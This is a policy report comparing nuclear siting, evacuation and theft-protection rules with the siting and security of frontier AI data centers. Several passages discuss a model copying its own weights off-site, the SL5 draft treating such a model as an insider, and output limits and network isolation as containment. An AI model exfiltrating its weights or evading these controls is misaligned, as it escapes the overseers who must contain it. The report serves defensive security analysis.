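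Here the starting point is fairly clear, as it is in a reactor accident, but it might not stay that way. If a model copied its own weights to outside machines, the developer would not know where the copies were running, just as after a theft.

Network isolation may be the nearest equivalent to the empty land around a reactor. A computer with no outside connection cannot attack a company, whether nearby or overseas. But isolation depends on wiring, software and the people who maintain them. Putting the machines in a desert instead of a city is unnecessary if the isolation works and does not help if it fails, as it did in July.

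### Sizing a zone for a hazard that does not fade

Section 50.160 of the federal nuclear regulations sizes a reactor's plume zone mainly by the distance at which the projected dose falls to 1 rem over 96 hours. In the worked example, the dose was 25 rem at half a mile and fell as distance to the power 1.5. If k stands for that power, the edge of the zone in miles is

r = 0.5 × 25^(1/k)

A smaller k means that the hazard fades more slowly, and the zone has to grow to compensate.

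| k | Distance at which the hazard falls to the limit |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.3 miles |
| 1 | 12.5 miles |
| 0.5 | About 310 miles |
| 0.25 | About 195,000 miles, most of the way to the Moon |
| 0 | No such distance |

No two places on Earth are more than about 12,500 miles apart, so once k falls to roughly 0.32, the zone covers the whole planet. When k is zero, the hazard is the same at every distance, so the method can only give a zone that covers the whole planet or no zone at all. Here it covers the planet, because the hazard is 25 times the limit everywhere. If the hazard had started below the limit, there would be no zone.

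Harm from a cyberattack can't be measured in rem, so a regulator would need another measure, such as the chance that an attack cripples an organization within 96 hours. Suppose the limit is 1%, a hospital with old, unpatched software has a 5% chance, and a bank with current software and a good security team has a 0.2% chance. Neither chance changes with distance from the cluster. If the bank is next door and the hospital is 5,000 miles away, a 10-mile zone includes the bank, which is below the limit, and leaves out the hospital. The regulator would instead need a list of organizations with weak defenses.

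An applicant could get a much smaller zone by counting only what physically leaves the building. A data center has no radioactive fuel. It could release smoke in a fire, or spill diesel from its backup generators, but neither would usually threaten people far beyond the site. The zone would end at the fence or close to it, and Section 50.160 would then require no plans to evacuate the neighbors.

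That outcome can be reasonable for a small reactor, because the calculation includes the main danger and shows that it is small outside the fence. The calculation for a cluster would leave out the main danger, so the applicant could fill in every number correctly and get the regulator's approval even though nobody had planned for a stolen model or a wave of attacks on hospitals.

### Three objections

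A dangerous model may well misbehave first at the site where its developer trains or tests it, and large training sites are easy to find. Belfield says that frontier training relies on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure and that governments could focus on five to ten companies. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This makes the comparison with nuclear energy more appealing to him. He acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough or if developers could train frontier models across many scattered sites.

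His argument convincingly supports inspecting clusters and being able to stop a training run there. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after the July incident, OpenAI paused some aspects of AI training for two weeks and announced new security measures. That response dealt with the danger at its source. But a known starting point meets only one of the four conditions, and it doesn't justify moving the neighbors. Evacuating everyone within ten miles of the cluster would not have made Hugging Face any less exposed.

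Some harms from AI would be regional. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and its *Cyber chief* attributes organizations' exposure to years of "tech on the cheap". If an attack cut off a region's electricity, the affected area would have a clear boundary on a map. People inside it would lose heating and light, hospitals would depend on generators, and some patients might have to move.

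Emergency planners should prepare for such an attack, but they need to map the area the power company serves. Their plan would be the same wherever the cluster running the attacker's model was located. It would cover the cluster's neighbors only if they used the same power company.

Reactor accidents can also cross borders, but fallout thins as it travels, so regulators still find planning zones useful. By the time Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden, the dose was far too low to cause radiation sickness. But a model's weights can be copied to Sweden in full, and someone there with the same chips could do as much with them as someone next door to the original cluster.

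## What the location of a data center does affect

A frontier cluster causes some problems for people who live beside it that it doesn't cause for people far away. Its cooling fans are noisy, it burns fuel, it uses a lot of water and power, and it can catch fire. In a war, it is a large target that cannot move. The government of the country where it stands can also send inspectors, and that country's courts can give its owner orders.

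### Noise

Most of a data center's noise comes from cooling. The American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* describes an almost continuous low-frequency sound from compressors and pumps that can be highly annoying to people in nearby homes and even a health risk.

Sound from a small source spreads out over an ever larger surface. At twice the distance, the same sound covers four times the area, so each square meter receives a quarter as much. The decibel scale is logarithmic, and a factor of four is about 6 decibels. If the level is L₀ at a distance r₀, the level at distance r is

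L = L₀ − 20 log₁₀(r/r₀)

For a machine that produces 70 decibels at 50 meters, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner in the same room, the formula gives:

| Distance | Sound level | Share of the sound intensity at 50 meters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 meters | 70 decibels | 100% |
| 100 meters | 64 decibels | 25% |
| 200 meters | 58 decibels | 6% |
| 400 meters | 52 decibels | 1.6% |
| 800 meters | 46 decibels | 0.4% |

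At 800 meters the machine is about as loud as a quiet office. The sound's intensity falls with the square of distance, somewhat faster than the radiation dose in the reactor example. A local government could therefore size a noise zone much as the NRC sizes a plume zone. With a limit of 50 decibels, the zone would end 500 meters from the machine.

Real sites are more complicated. Ten such machines side by side are 10 decibels louder than one, so the sound doesn't fall to 50 decibels until about 1.6 kilometers away. Close to a long row of cooling units, the level drops by only about 3 decibels each time the distance doubles. Walls and hills block some of the sound, but they are less effective against a low hum.

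Fairfax County, Virginia, prohibits new data centers within 200 feet (61 meters) of homes and residential districts. In the example, a person at that distance would still hear about 68 decibels, so the setback by itself does little about noise. Fairfax also requires outdoor cooling and backup power equipment to be farther from homes than the building itself must be. Every applicant must submit a study showing that the site will comply with the county's noise ordinance, and this requirement probably protects neighbors more than the 200-foot setback does.

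### Exhaust, fire, water and power

Exhaust from backup generators or on-site turbines thins out in the wind as a radioactive plume does, and the same dispersion formula applies. People living nearby breathe the most concentrated exhaust. The exhaust also contains nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight over several hours to form smog, so the smog may be worst many miles downwind.

Data centers keep batteries and diesel for power cuts, and both can burn. Such a fire meets all four conditions for a useful protective zone, since the smoke thins as it travels and people downwind can usually get out of its way. In January 2025, a fire at a battery storage plant in Moss Landing, California, led officials to evacuate more than a thousand people. That plant stored electricity for the grid and held far more batteries than a data center normally needs for backup, so its fire is closer to a worst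 case than a typical one.

A data center fire can affect many more people through the loss of the computers than through smoke. When batteries caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025, hundreds of public online services went down across the country.

A data center strains water and power supplies for the customers who share its utilities, however far away they live. A household 50 miles away that shares a utility with a data center may pay for new power lines, while a household across the road with a different utility may pay nothing. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) gives examples. In Mesa, Arizona, a 2019 deal let Google pay $6.08 per 1,000 gallons of water while residents paid $10.80. In Newton County, Georgia, residents reported dry taps after Meta built a data center nearby. The power company Exelon estimated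 that exempting one 480-megawatt customer from grid charges would cost its residential customers $121 million a year, or about $26 per household.

Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, cites a 31% rise in average residential electricity prices from 2020 to 2025, but general inflation could account for most of that. Exelon has its own interest in the argument because it collects the grid charges. The local examples are more persuasive because a town's water system has a fixed capacity, and one very large new customer can use up much of it.

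### The turbines outside Memphis

The best-documented recent dispute over a data center's exhaust concerns xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. Its Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, and the gas turbines that power it are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its gas turbines would be exempt from air permits because it considered them mobile (each sat on a trailer) and temporary (each would stay for less than 12 months). In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, alleging that they had installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint,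 the site had at least 27 turbines by then, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

The Justice Department tried to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reported its argument that the NAACP could not pursue the suit over the government's objection. The court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the state regulator had given xAI fair notice of its view, but that this view did not bind the court. She also found that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules.

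The ruling lets the case continue and does not decide what xAI owes. The NAACP wants pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which comes to about $45 million for one violation that lasts a year. A penalty of that size would matter to most companies, though perhaps less to one racing to train a frontier model.

None of these arguments depends on what Colossus 2 computes. The same turbines would raise the same questions if they powered a steel mill. Zoning rules don't depend on what a data center computes either. Fairfax County defines a data center as a facility with large computer systems that store and process data for users elsewhere, which covers both a bank's archive and a frontier AI cluster. The county requires a special permit for data centers with more than 40,000 square feet of floor area in commercial districts or 80,000 in industrial ones.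 Atlanta requires developers who need such a permit to submit plans for saving water and using energy.

A 2025 executive order speeds up federal reviews for large AI data centers and the power plants that serve them, but it does not override local zoning, according to the American Planning Association. Relatively few local codes have explicit rules for data centers, so many towns have to decide what they want after a developer has applied.

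### The ballots of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and took the side of limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists what they voted on:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
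| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step toward a project | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement for large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

These results don't measure national opinion, since 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio and measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a project. They are still very one-sided, and voters also favored limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year.

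Voters' reasons for opposing data centers were mostly local. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) mentions electricity costs, local control, and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years.

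The measures also concern land, power and water. Grove City, Ohio, will now require a public vote on any development, whether or not it is a data center, that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

### Local consent as a hold on AI

Some opponents of data centers are concerned about more than local effects. Food & Water Watch calls for a halt to all new data centers until the country has a regulatory framework, citing water, noise and electricity bills, but also lost jobs, deepfake videos and chatbots that endanger children. Few people with these concerns have a say in how a company trains its models. But every model needs a building, and the building needs land, power and usually a permit, so a town can have some influence over the technology by refusing the permit.

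This argument has some merit. Suffolk County had no authority over nuclear safety, yet its refusal to plan an evacuation helped end the Shoreham reactor. Computing capacity is scarce, and developers are in a hurry. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists local opposition among the constraints on building in the United States and reports that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states. A limit on power use also affects the biggest clusters most, so Grove City's 20-megawatt threshold crudely identifies the sites where frontier training could happen.

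An AI cluster is easier to build elsewhere than the Shoreham nuclear plant was. Shoreham had to be near its customers on Long Island, and its owner had already spent billions of dollars there. If one county rejects a cluster, the developer can build in the next county and serve the same customers over the internet. People in the first county get less noise and cheaper power, but no protection from the model itself. Bans in a few dozen towns probably affect where clusters are built far more than what they are used for.

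A statewide or national moratorium would have more force than a local one, because it could slow the growth of computing capacity and give legislators something to bargain with. It would not affect existing clusters, and it would block hospitals' data centers as well as AI companies'. It could also push construction abroad. Brookings describes governments that offer AI companies cheap energy, fast permits and large subsidies, and American voters and regulators would have less influence over a cluster in one of those countries than over one in Ohio.

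### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in retaliation for a military campaign by the United States and Israel. AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression did further damage. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

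Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, explains that Amazon gives each AWS region at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers that are physically separate but within 60 miles of one another, so that if one data center fails, others can take over its work. This works well for a fire or a burst pipe, which affects one place at a time, but less well in a war, when an enemy can hit several zones in the same week. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole AWS region there went offline.

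About a month after the first strikes, an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). The claim came from one side in the war, and Amazon's later statements don't establish whether it is true.

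Amazon's account of the final losses is more reliable, since the company had reason to play them down. On September 15 AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Markovic (2026) quotes the statements in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. A customer with a copy in Europe lost some time but no data.

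The damage has made it harder to promote the Gulf as a location for frontier clusters. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that the Amazon sites were still offline, months after the attacks.

The strikes show that a state will attack commercial data centers and that repairs can take many months, but they are poor evidence about whether one country would bomb another to stop an AI project. The targets were cloud sites whose customers included banks and payment companies, and Iran was punishing the United States and its allies. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

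### Building far from cities

The proposal closest to the population distance rules for reactors comes from military strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises countries to build large AI data centers in remote places, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city.

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one country seemed about to build it alone, its rivals might fear permanent military inferiority. In their view, the rivals would sabotage the project instead of waiting. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could begin with spies and hackers and escalate to missiles. A missile strike on a data center in a desert would put far fewer bystanders at risk than one in a suburb, and a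 strike that killed few people would be less likely to set off a general war. Cold War planners applied the same principle, called city avoidance, to missile silos.

This makes sense as protection for neighbors, because a strike happens at a known place and its blast weakens quickly with distance. By a standard rule for explosions, eight times as much explosive only doubles the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure, so a few miles of empty land would be ample against an accurate conventional warhead, though not against a nuclear weapon. Unlike the harm from noise or exhaust, this danger depends partly on what the machines compute, because a rival that followed the theory would hit a cluster training a dangerous model and spare one that runs shopping websites.

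The distances required around a reactor depend on the radioactive material inside it, whereas in an attack on a data center, the attacker brings the explosive. The land around the data center would protect people from that explosive but not from the model.

Companies are already building data centers away from cities for commercial reasons. The Modern War Institute reports that 67% of new American data centers are going to rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Training can happen far from a model's users. Inference is less flexible because responses are faster when users are nearby, but a company could keep its smaller inference sites near cities and put only its largest training clusters in remote places.

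Remote campuses also concentrate economic value in fewer places. The Modern War Institute describes plans for a 13,000-acre site in Montana and a proposed 40,000-acre one in Utah, and warns that a few dozen such sites could become so important to the economy that the military would have to plan how to defend them. An attacker would need to hit fewer targets and would kill fewer civilians.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) summarizes the rural siting idea as building data centers where rivals could target them without civilian casualties. This makes strikes easier to contemplate, which is partly the point within MAIM, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. It also gives people who doubt that the standoff would stay stable a reason to dislike the policy. A reactor's exclusion area involves no such trade-off, since empty land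 around a plant does not make a meltdown more likely.

AI Frontiers' main objection is that rivals could not see each other's progress well enough. Satellite images show buildings, but a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm, which they would not show. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than competing American models. A country might therefore miss a real threat, or bomb a cluster that was only running a national cloud service. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that states should learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, but AI Frontiers doubts that the United States or China would do so accurately and in time.

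Even a successful strike might achieve little. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* simulates attacks on each country's AI computing capacity by removing some capacity from a forecast of its growth and calculating how much later a developer would reach a given level of AI.

- Destroying 50% to 90% of existing capacity had surprisingly little effect, because each year's new chips add more than the last.
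- Attacking chip factories early caused much longer delays, but the effect faded once a country had already installed most of the chips it needed.
- No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.
- A government could offset much of the damage by seizing the surviving chips and giving them to its leading developer.

The results depend heavily on guesses about how fast chips and algorithms will improve, and they cover only attacks on computing, not attacks on power stations or researchers. But they suggest that a serious campaign would have to hit several dozen targets, including some that a data center siting rule would not cover. The most valuable early targets would include TSMC's chip factories, many of which are in or near Taiwanese cities.

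Burying clusters would also help protect them, but Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it costly. Brookings similarly considers reinforced buildings and air defenses costly, and they might still fail against a long series of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

Building the largest training clusters away from towns is therefore a sensible precaution where it costs little, whatever one thinks of MAIM. It would work best as a general preference, like the NRC's for less populated land. A firm minimum distance would be hard to calculate because it would depend on which weapons an enemy would use, and the enemy may not have chosen them yet.

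### A place where officials can act

So far this report has treated the site as a buffer between people and a hazard, but it is also a place where officials can act. They can visit it, measure it, cut off its power or order its owner to stop. Their ability to do this depends on whether they know about the site, whether they can get in and whose law applies, and hardly at all on the distance to the next town.

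Girish Sastry and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but AI chips are physical objects. Governments can detect large collections of them, count them and deny them to particular users. A frontier cluster may use as much electricity as a city and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so it would be hard to hide from satellites.

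*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training run on the seabed, using computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Power and cooling would be manageable, but connecting the chips and repairing them by hand would be much harder. Only a rich state that valued secrecy above cost and speed could do it. Inspectors could look for such a site by its heat or sound, or with optical and radar imaging. Teague and colleagues thought a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise a cluster as an ordinary industrial plant on land. This is only moderately reassuring, because inspectors would have many industrial plants to check.

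*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes two siting rules to make inspection easier. The first is that AI chips should not share a data center with other computing, because inspectors could learn something about the work inside from the building's total power draw, and other power-hungry work would spoil the measurement. The second is that AI data centers should not be on sensitive military sites, where a foreign inspector might see things the host country wants to keep secret. Neither rule would require a data center to be farther from a town.

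National borders matter even more. An American regulator could order an operator in Iowa to use the safety brake that Brad Smith proposed. If the building were in Abu Dhabi, the regulator could still pressure an American operator, or a foreign one that wanted more American chips, but only the UAE could send in its police.

The choice of host country is pressing because President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A host could also use its position as leverage in a dispute, and moving a cluster out would be slow and expensive. Brookings asks which workloads belong in which countries, and on what conditions, rather than concluding that companies should keep everything at home. For example, answering customers'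 questions from a data center in the Gulf might be acceptable even if training the next frontier model there would not be.

A site can be a good buffer and a poor place for officials to act, or the reverse:

| Site | Protection for townspeople from noise, fumes or a strike | Access for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial building in an American city | Poor | Good for US regulators |
| Commercial campus in rural Montana | Good | Good for US regulators |
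| Remote American military base | Good | Good for the US military, poor for foreign inspectors |
| Remote campus in the Gulf | Good | Depends on the host government |

An isolated military base might be the best site for a planner concerned only with avoiding cities, but it could be the worst for a treaty inspector, because the fence that keeps the public away from the cluster would also keep the inspector out.

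## Protecting model weights, and nuclear rules for material that can be stolen

At some nuclear sites, the main worry is theft rather than a leak. A few kilograms of stolen plutonium could help build a bomb for use in any city in the world, so keeping the plant away from the nearest town would do little good. US law deals with theft separately from siting and evacuation, in Parts 70, 73 and 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. These parts cover licenses to possess nuclear material, its physical protection, and the accounting that reveals whether any is missing. Model weights can also be stolen, so these rules are a more promising precedent for a frontier cluster than the siting rules in Part 100.

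### Type and quantity of material

The strictest rules apply to strategic special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235. eCFR's *§ 73.2 Definitions*, in the government's online copy of the regulations, gives a formula for adding them together:

grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A total of 5,000 grams or more is a "formula quantity", or Category I. Five kilograms of uranium-235 or two kilograms of plutonium reach that total. The formula counts each gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams, presumably because a bomb needs less plutonium than uranium-235. A plant with three kilograms of uranium-235 and one of plutonium therefore has 5,500 grams by the formula, although neither amount would reach the threshold alone.

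The table gives the thresholds for a site that holds only one kind of material.

| Category | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2,000 g | 5,000 g | – | – |
| II | 500 g | 1,000 g | 10,000 g | – |
| III | 15 g | 15 g | 1,000 g | 10,000 g |

Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%. A hundred tonnes of fresh fuel at 4% contain four tonnes of uranium-235 and still belong in Category III, because nobody could make a bomb from that fuel without enriching it much further. So the fresh fuel for a reactor that could contaminate a whole region is in the lowest category for theft, while a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a small workshop are in the highest. (Power reactors have armed guards too, mainly against sabotage.)

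None of these thresholds depends on how many people live nearby. The eCFR's *§ 73.60 Additional requirements for physical protection at non-power reactors* requires extra protection at research reactors at the same 5,000-gram threshold, whether the reactor is on a city campus or in a desert.

Distance does matter in two small ways. A company with several sites close together may have to count all their material as one stock. Guards also need an "isolation zone", a strip beside a fence or wall kept clear of anything that could hide a person. The strip is empty, like much of a reactor's exclusion area, but it is there to give the guards a clear view.

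### Guards and accounts

An operator has to plan for a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers its defenses must withstand. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes well-trained attackers who have automatic weapons and explosives and are willing to kill or be killed. They may attack through several entrances at once, or rely on stealth or deception. An employee may be helping them by disabling alarms, or only by passing on information. The operator must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks.

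The design basis threat has one version for sabotage and another for theft, with almost identical attackers. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that the theft version applies to fuel plants with Category I material. Such a plant keeps the material in a vault, or in a building whose walls, roof and floor all count as barriers.

Guards can miss a patient thief who takes a little at a time, so the plant also has to keep accounts. eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* sets the requirements for sites with at least five formula kilograms, other than reactors and a few other kinds of facility:

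- For material in process, the plant needs a statistical test with at least a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms. It has three working days to do so for one class of material and seven calendar days for another.
- For sealed items in a vault, it needs a 99% chance of detecting the same loss within 30 or 60 days.
- If a loss seems to exceed five formula kilograms, the plant generally has to suspend the related work, and it must phone the NRC within 24 hours.
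- At least every six months, staff measure the whole stock and compare it with the records.
- The records must be good enough to expose falsification by any one employee, or by certain pairs of employees working together.

The rules are statistical because measurements are never exact and some material always sticks to pipes and filters. After an inventory, the plant must investigate any gap larger than both three standard errors and a fixed amount, which is 200 grams for plutonium.

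On June 23, 2026, the NRC proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with performance standards, which would let operators choose their own methods if they can show that these work (NRC, 2026). The announcement covers power reactors, used fuel storage and organizations that handle classified or safeguards information. It does not mention fuel plants with formula quantities.

A regulator for AI security would face the same choice between detailed rules and performance standards. Inspectors can check detailed rules more easily, for example by measuring the height of a fence. But hacking methods change much faster than physical break-in methods, so performance standards are probably the better choice for model weights.

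### How fast a model can leave

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so the whole model could leave the building in about 13 minutes. If hardware limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes about 11.6 days.

A limit on traffic also restricts legitimate use. The last column below assumes each user receives 200 characters of text per second, faster than anyone can read.

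| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time for one terabyte to leave | Users who can receive text at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | About 6 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 600,000 |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 500 |

Experts disagree sharply about such limits. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND interviewed 32 people, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. Some thought that limiting output was extremely useful and would hardly disturb normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about the disruption if they had different sites in mind. A limit of one megabyte per second would cripple a data center with millions of customers, but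 it might be enough for a few hundred researchers working with an unreleased model.

A limit on the rate at which data can leave a facility works only if the company detects the theft before the whole model has been copied out. The limit must therefore be lower than the model's size divided by the time the company needs to detect an intruder. If detection takes 30 days, the shorter of the NRC's time limits for sealed items in a vault, the limit for a one-terabyte model must be below about 386 kilobytes per second. If detection takes three days, the limit can be ten times higher. Large models are easier to protect this way than small ones because they take longer to copy at any given rate.

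### An inventory with nothing missing

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would still balance after any number of thefts. The developer instead has to monitor who opens the files and how much data leaves the building. RAND recommended that companies log every sensitive use of the weights and track every authorized copy. Those records can help investigators determine how a theft happened, but they will not include the thief's copy.

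One aim of the nuclear accounting rules is to help recover stolen material. Recovering plutonium takes it away from the thief, but police who delete a stolen model from a computer cannot know whether another copy exists elsewhere. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

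Grading by quantity doesn't work for model weights either. Two kilograms of plutonium are more useful to a bomb maker than one, but a thief gains almost nothing from a second copy of a model because he can make his own, and half a model would probably not run at all. A regulator would have to grade models by what they can do, which is harder to measure than mass and can change after the weights are finished, as people find better ways to use them.

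### Secrets, software and Vermeer's warning

Model weights are more like the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb than like plutonium. Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, and concluded that knowledge and software are far harder to govern than physical things. A 1946 law prohibited Americans from exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon three years later. Once a nuclear secret leaked, it could not be made secret again, and a determined country could also reach the same result through its own research. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore came to focus on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which governments can monitor.

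Vermeer uses encryption software as a warning. The US government classified it as a munition and restricted exports of strong versions until about the end of the 1990s. The controls probably slowed its global spread, but motivated users still got it. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption also ended up in technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to it in 2023. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any policy that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

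His warning is sound for anything already public, but weaker for weights a developer has kept private. The mathematics of modern encryption was public, and a good programmer could write the software from a published description, but nobody can reproduce a frontier model that way. Someone who cannot steal the weights has to pay for another training run. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. One company can also guard a few copies of a large file much more easily than a government can stop thousands of programmers from sharing a small one.

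Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other ways to lose a technological lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the design know-how behind a model, some of which an employee could pass on in a brief conversation. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so the 44 kinds of attack in the paper have no single target file.

A competitor can also learn from a model through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI warned in September that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models. The original model's developer can look for suspicious accounts, but locking up the weights does not prevent distillation,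 because the product is meant to send answers to customers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system could probably stop. These levels are closer to the NRC's design-basis threat than to its material categories.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
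| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, and chips that protect weights during use |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

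RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

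Since then, a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force has started to turn level 5 into specifications for buildings. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft puts everything that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave" with no connection to outside networks. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, so the limit still works if the other defenses fail. The limit protects the weights only if the model is much larger than the results its users need, and the draft calls for other controls where it isn't.

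Each enclave must be in a single building, with no direct network link to another enclave. Staff who want to move more data than the limit allows would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's help.

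The draft treats a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a kind of insider. Many of the defenses against foreign spies would also work against such a model, but the draft leaves measures designed specifically for it to a later version.

The draft sets many requirements for the building, such as double-door entrances, shielding against stray radio signals and a ban on wireless devices. These protect the weights equally well wherever the building is.

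The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It thanks the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, though being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants the country to move faster and proposes a national effort to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

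### Where developers stand

The leading American developers are apparently well short of that goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report of December 4, in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. That level should keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers.

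That is a secondhand account of what unnamed people said, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own documents. The company's voluntary safety policy sets its own security standard, ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) records that the company narrowed this standard in May 2025, so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so a company that met only the narrower standard could well fall just below it.

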